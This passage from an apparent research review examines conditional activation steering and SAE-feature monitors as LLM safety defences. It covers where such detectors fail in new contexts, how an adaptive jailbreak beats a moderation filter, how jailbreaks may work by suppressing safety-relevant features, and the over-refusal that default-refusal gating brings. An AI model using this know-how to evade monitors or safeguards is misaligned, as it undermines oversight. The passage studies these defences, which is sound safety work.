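Eshraghi and colleagues use the same direction to detect where steering is needed and to steer. Low activity along that direction shows that the text lacks whatever the direction represents, but not that adding it will help. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering had failed. In the most common group, which made up 30–90% of failures, the model's activity pointed against the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept in those prompts. A rule that steers hardest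 where activity along the direction is lowest may therefore apply much of its steering where steering can't work, although the two studies tested different tasks.

None of these rules directly checks whether the change lowers risk. For a small dose, a researcher could check this in each prompt by computing the slope d · g. This requires a measure of risk whose gradient can be computed through the model, and the slope may not correctly predict the effect of larger doses. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* leaves principled rules for setting the dose in each prompt to future work.

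### When the detector meets a new context

The detector's condition is also a label. Lee and colleagues call their condition vector "harmful" because it separated two sets of prompts, but like any readout, it may not transfer to another task.

Cho and Kweon saw this happen in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), when they tried to steer models towards valid reasoning. Their gate compared each token's activity with examples from short concluding sentences, and a classifier could separate valid from invalid examples with a score of 0.88. On a new task, identifying fallacies, the gate opened on 98% of tokens, so it behaved like ordinary steering. The margin by which Qwen3-8B favoured the valid answer fell from 3.96 to 0.74. Cho and Kweon attribute this to the difference between the example sentences and the task. In the toy model, a gate that opens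 in 98% of prompts in both contexts gives an average effect of +0.784 when 90% of prompts have c = 1, almost as bad as the +0.8 without a gate.

A detector can also work as intended and still not help when nobody knows which context reverses the effect. Suppose the gate opens for 95% of questions about poison, but the effect reverses in long role-plays, which nobody has tested. If the gate opens equally often inside and outside role-play, the average effect is 0.95(2q − 1), where q is the share of questions in role-play. The gate shrinks the effect slightly but doesn't change its sign. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all steering evaluations use single messages. There is therefore little evidence of how well gates work late in a conversation, when even a direction for "factual" can change its meaning.

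One precaution is to steer less in unfamiliar prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) scores how unusual each prompt is compared with a reference set. It reduces steering in proportion to how unusual the prompt is once the score passes a chosen level, and switches steering off if the prompt is more unusual than every prompt in the set. This limits the damage from an unknown reversal, but only if the prompt looks unusual at the layer where the software checks it. It also gives attackers a reason to write unusual prompts if steering was keeping the model safe.

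Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison so that the model refused by default and answered only one chosen category of prompt. This also worked on gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which they had used to build the gate. It worked better when the permitted category was hate speech, which was very different from the others, than when it was legal opinions. Refusing whatever the gate does not recognise suits a narrow assistant, but in a general one it would bring back the over-refusal that the gate was meant to prevent.

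### Monitoring, hypotheses and prompting

Conditional steering works only if the detector is reliable and the direction has the expected effect, while monitoring requires only the reliable detector. If a feature is active on harmful requests, developers can use it to block an answer or send the answer to a person for review, without knowing what strengthening the feature would do. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats SAE features as probes without known labels, with the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. A label based on a feature's activations describes what the encoder detects, and a monitor uses only the encoder. The monitor can still miss harmful requests or raise false alarms in new contexts, but it doesn't push the model into an unfamiliar state.

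Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with OpenAI's moderation service, a separate text classifier that does not use SAE features. Filtering prompts with this service gave safety scores of 78.9 to 84.3 on the fixed jailbreaks, higher than CC-Delta achieved on any of the four models at the 10-point limit. The researchers used the undefended model's usefulness scores for the filter, so those scores don't account for harmless requests the filter would have blocked. Against the adaptive jailbreak, the filter scored only 36 to 39. CC-Delta did better on three of the four models when allowed to lower usefulness by up to 25 points, but on none at the 10-point limit. The team sees the two methods as complementary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes SafeSwitch, which combines monitoring and steering by using a monitor of the model's internal activity to turn on refusal steering when needed.

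Features can also suggest hypotheses. The labels of the 25 top-ranked CC-Delta features for Llama include freedom of speech, health-conscious drinks, musicians and Java code. As with Morise's features for polite phrases, most of these labels have no obvious link to safety. All 25 features were less active when jailbreak text surrounded the request, and only six fired at all in that context. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may often work by suppressing features that the bare request would activate. They don't treat the labels as an explanation, and they propose controlled experiments to test what the features do in other contexts. Effective defence often took tens or hundreds of features together, so even a correct label on one feature would explain little.

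Prompting is a simpler alternative because it doesn't require an SAE or access to the model's activity. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept, including single SAE features and a steering method whose strength varies by token. No steering method had a stronger effect than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. When the researchers switched from English to other languages, the intended effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to grow. The benchmark tests whether a model can be made to mention a concept, not whether it can be made to refuse harmful requests.

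Other comparisons favour steering. Lee and colleagues found that, for most subjects, their gate was better than a written instruction at restricting a model to one subject. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns a dose for each token to imitate the effect of a prompt. The method compared well with prompting on one benchmark, but prompting remained better for complex instructions. Prompts can also have unwanted effects that depend on context. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safety instruction made attacks on one topic slightly more successful. A developer can test a written instruction and a gated feature on the same prompts, and keep the feature only if it reduces harmful answers further without making the model refuse more harmless requests.
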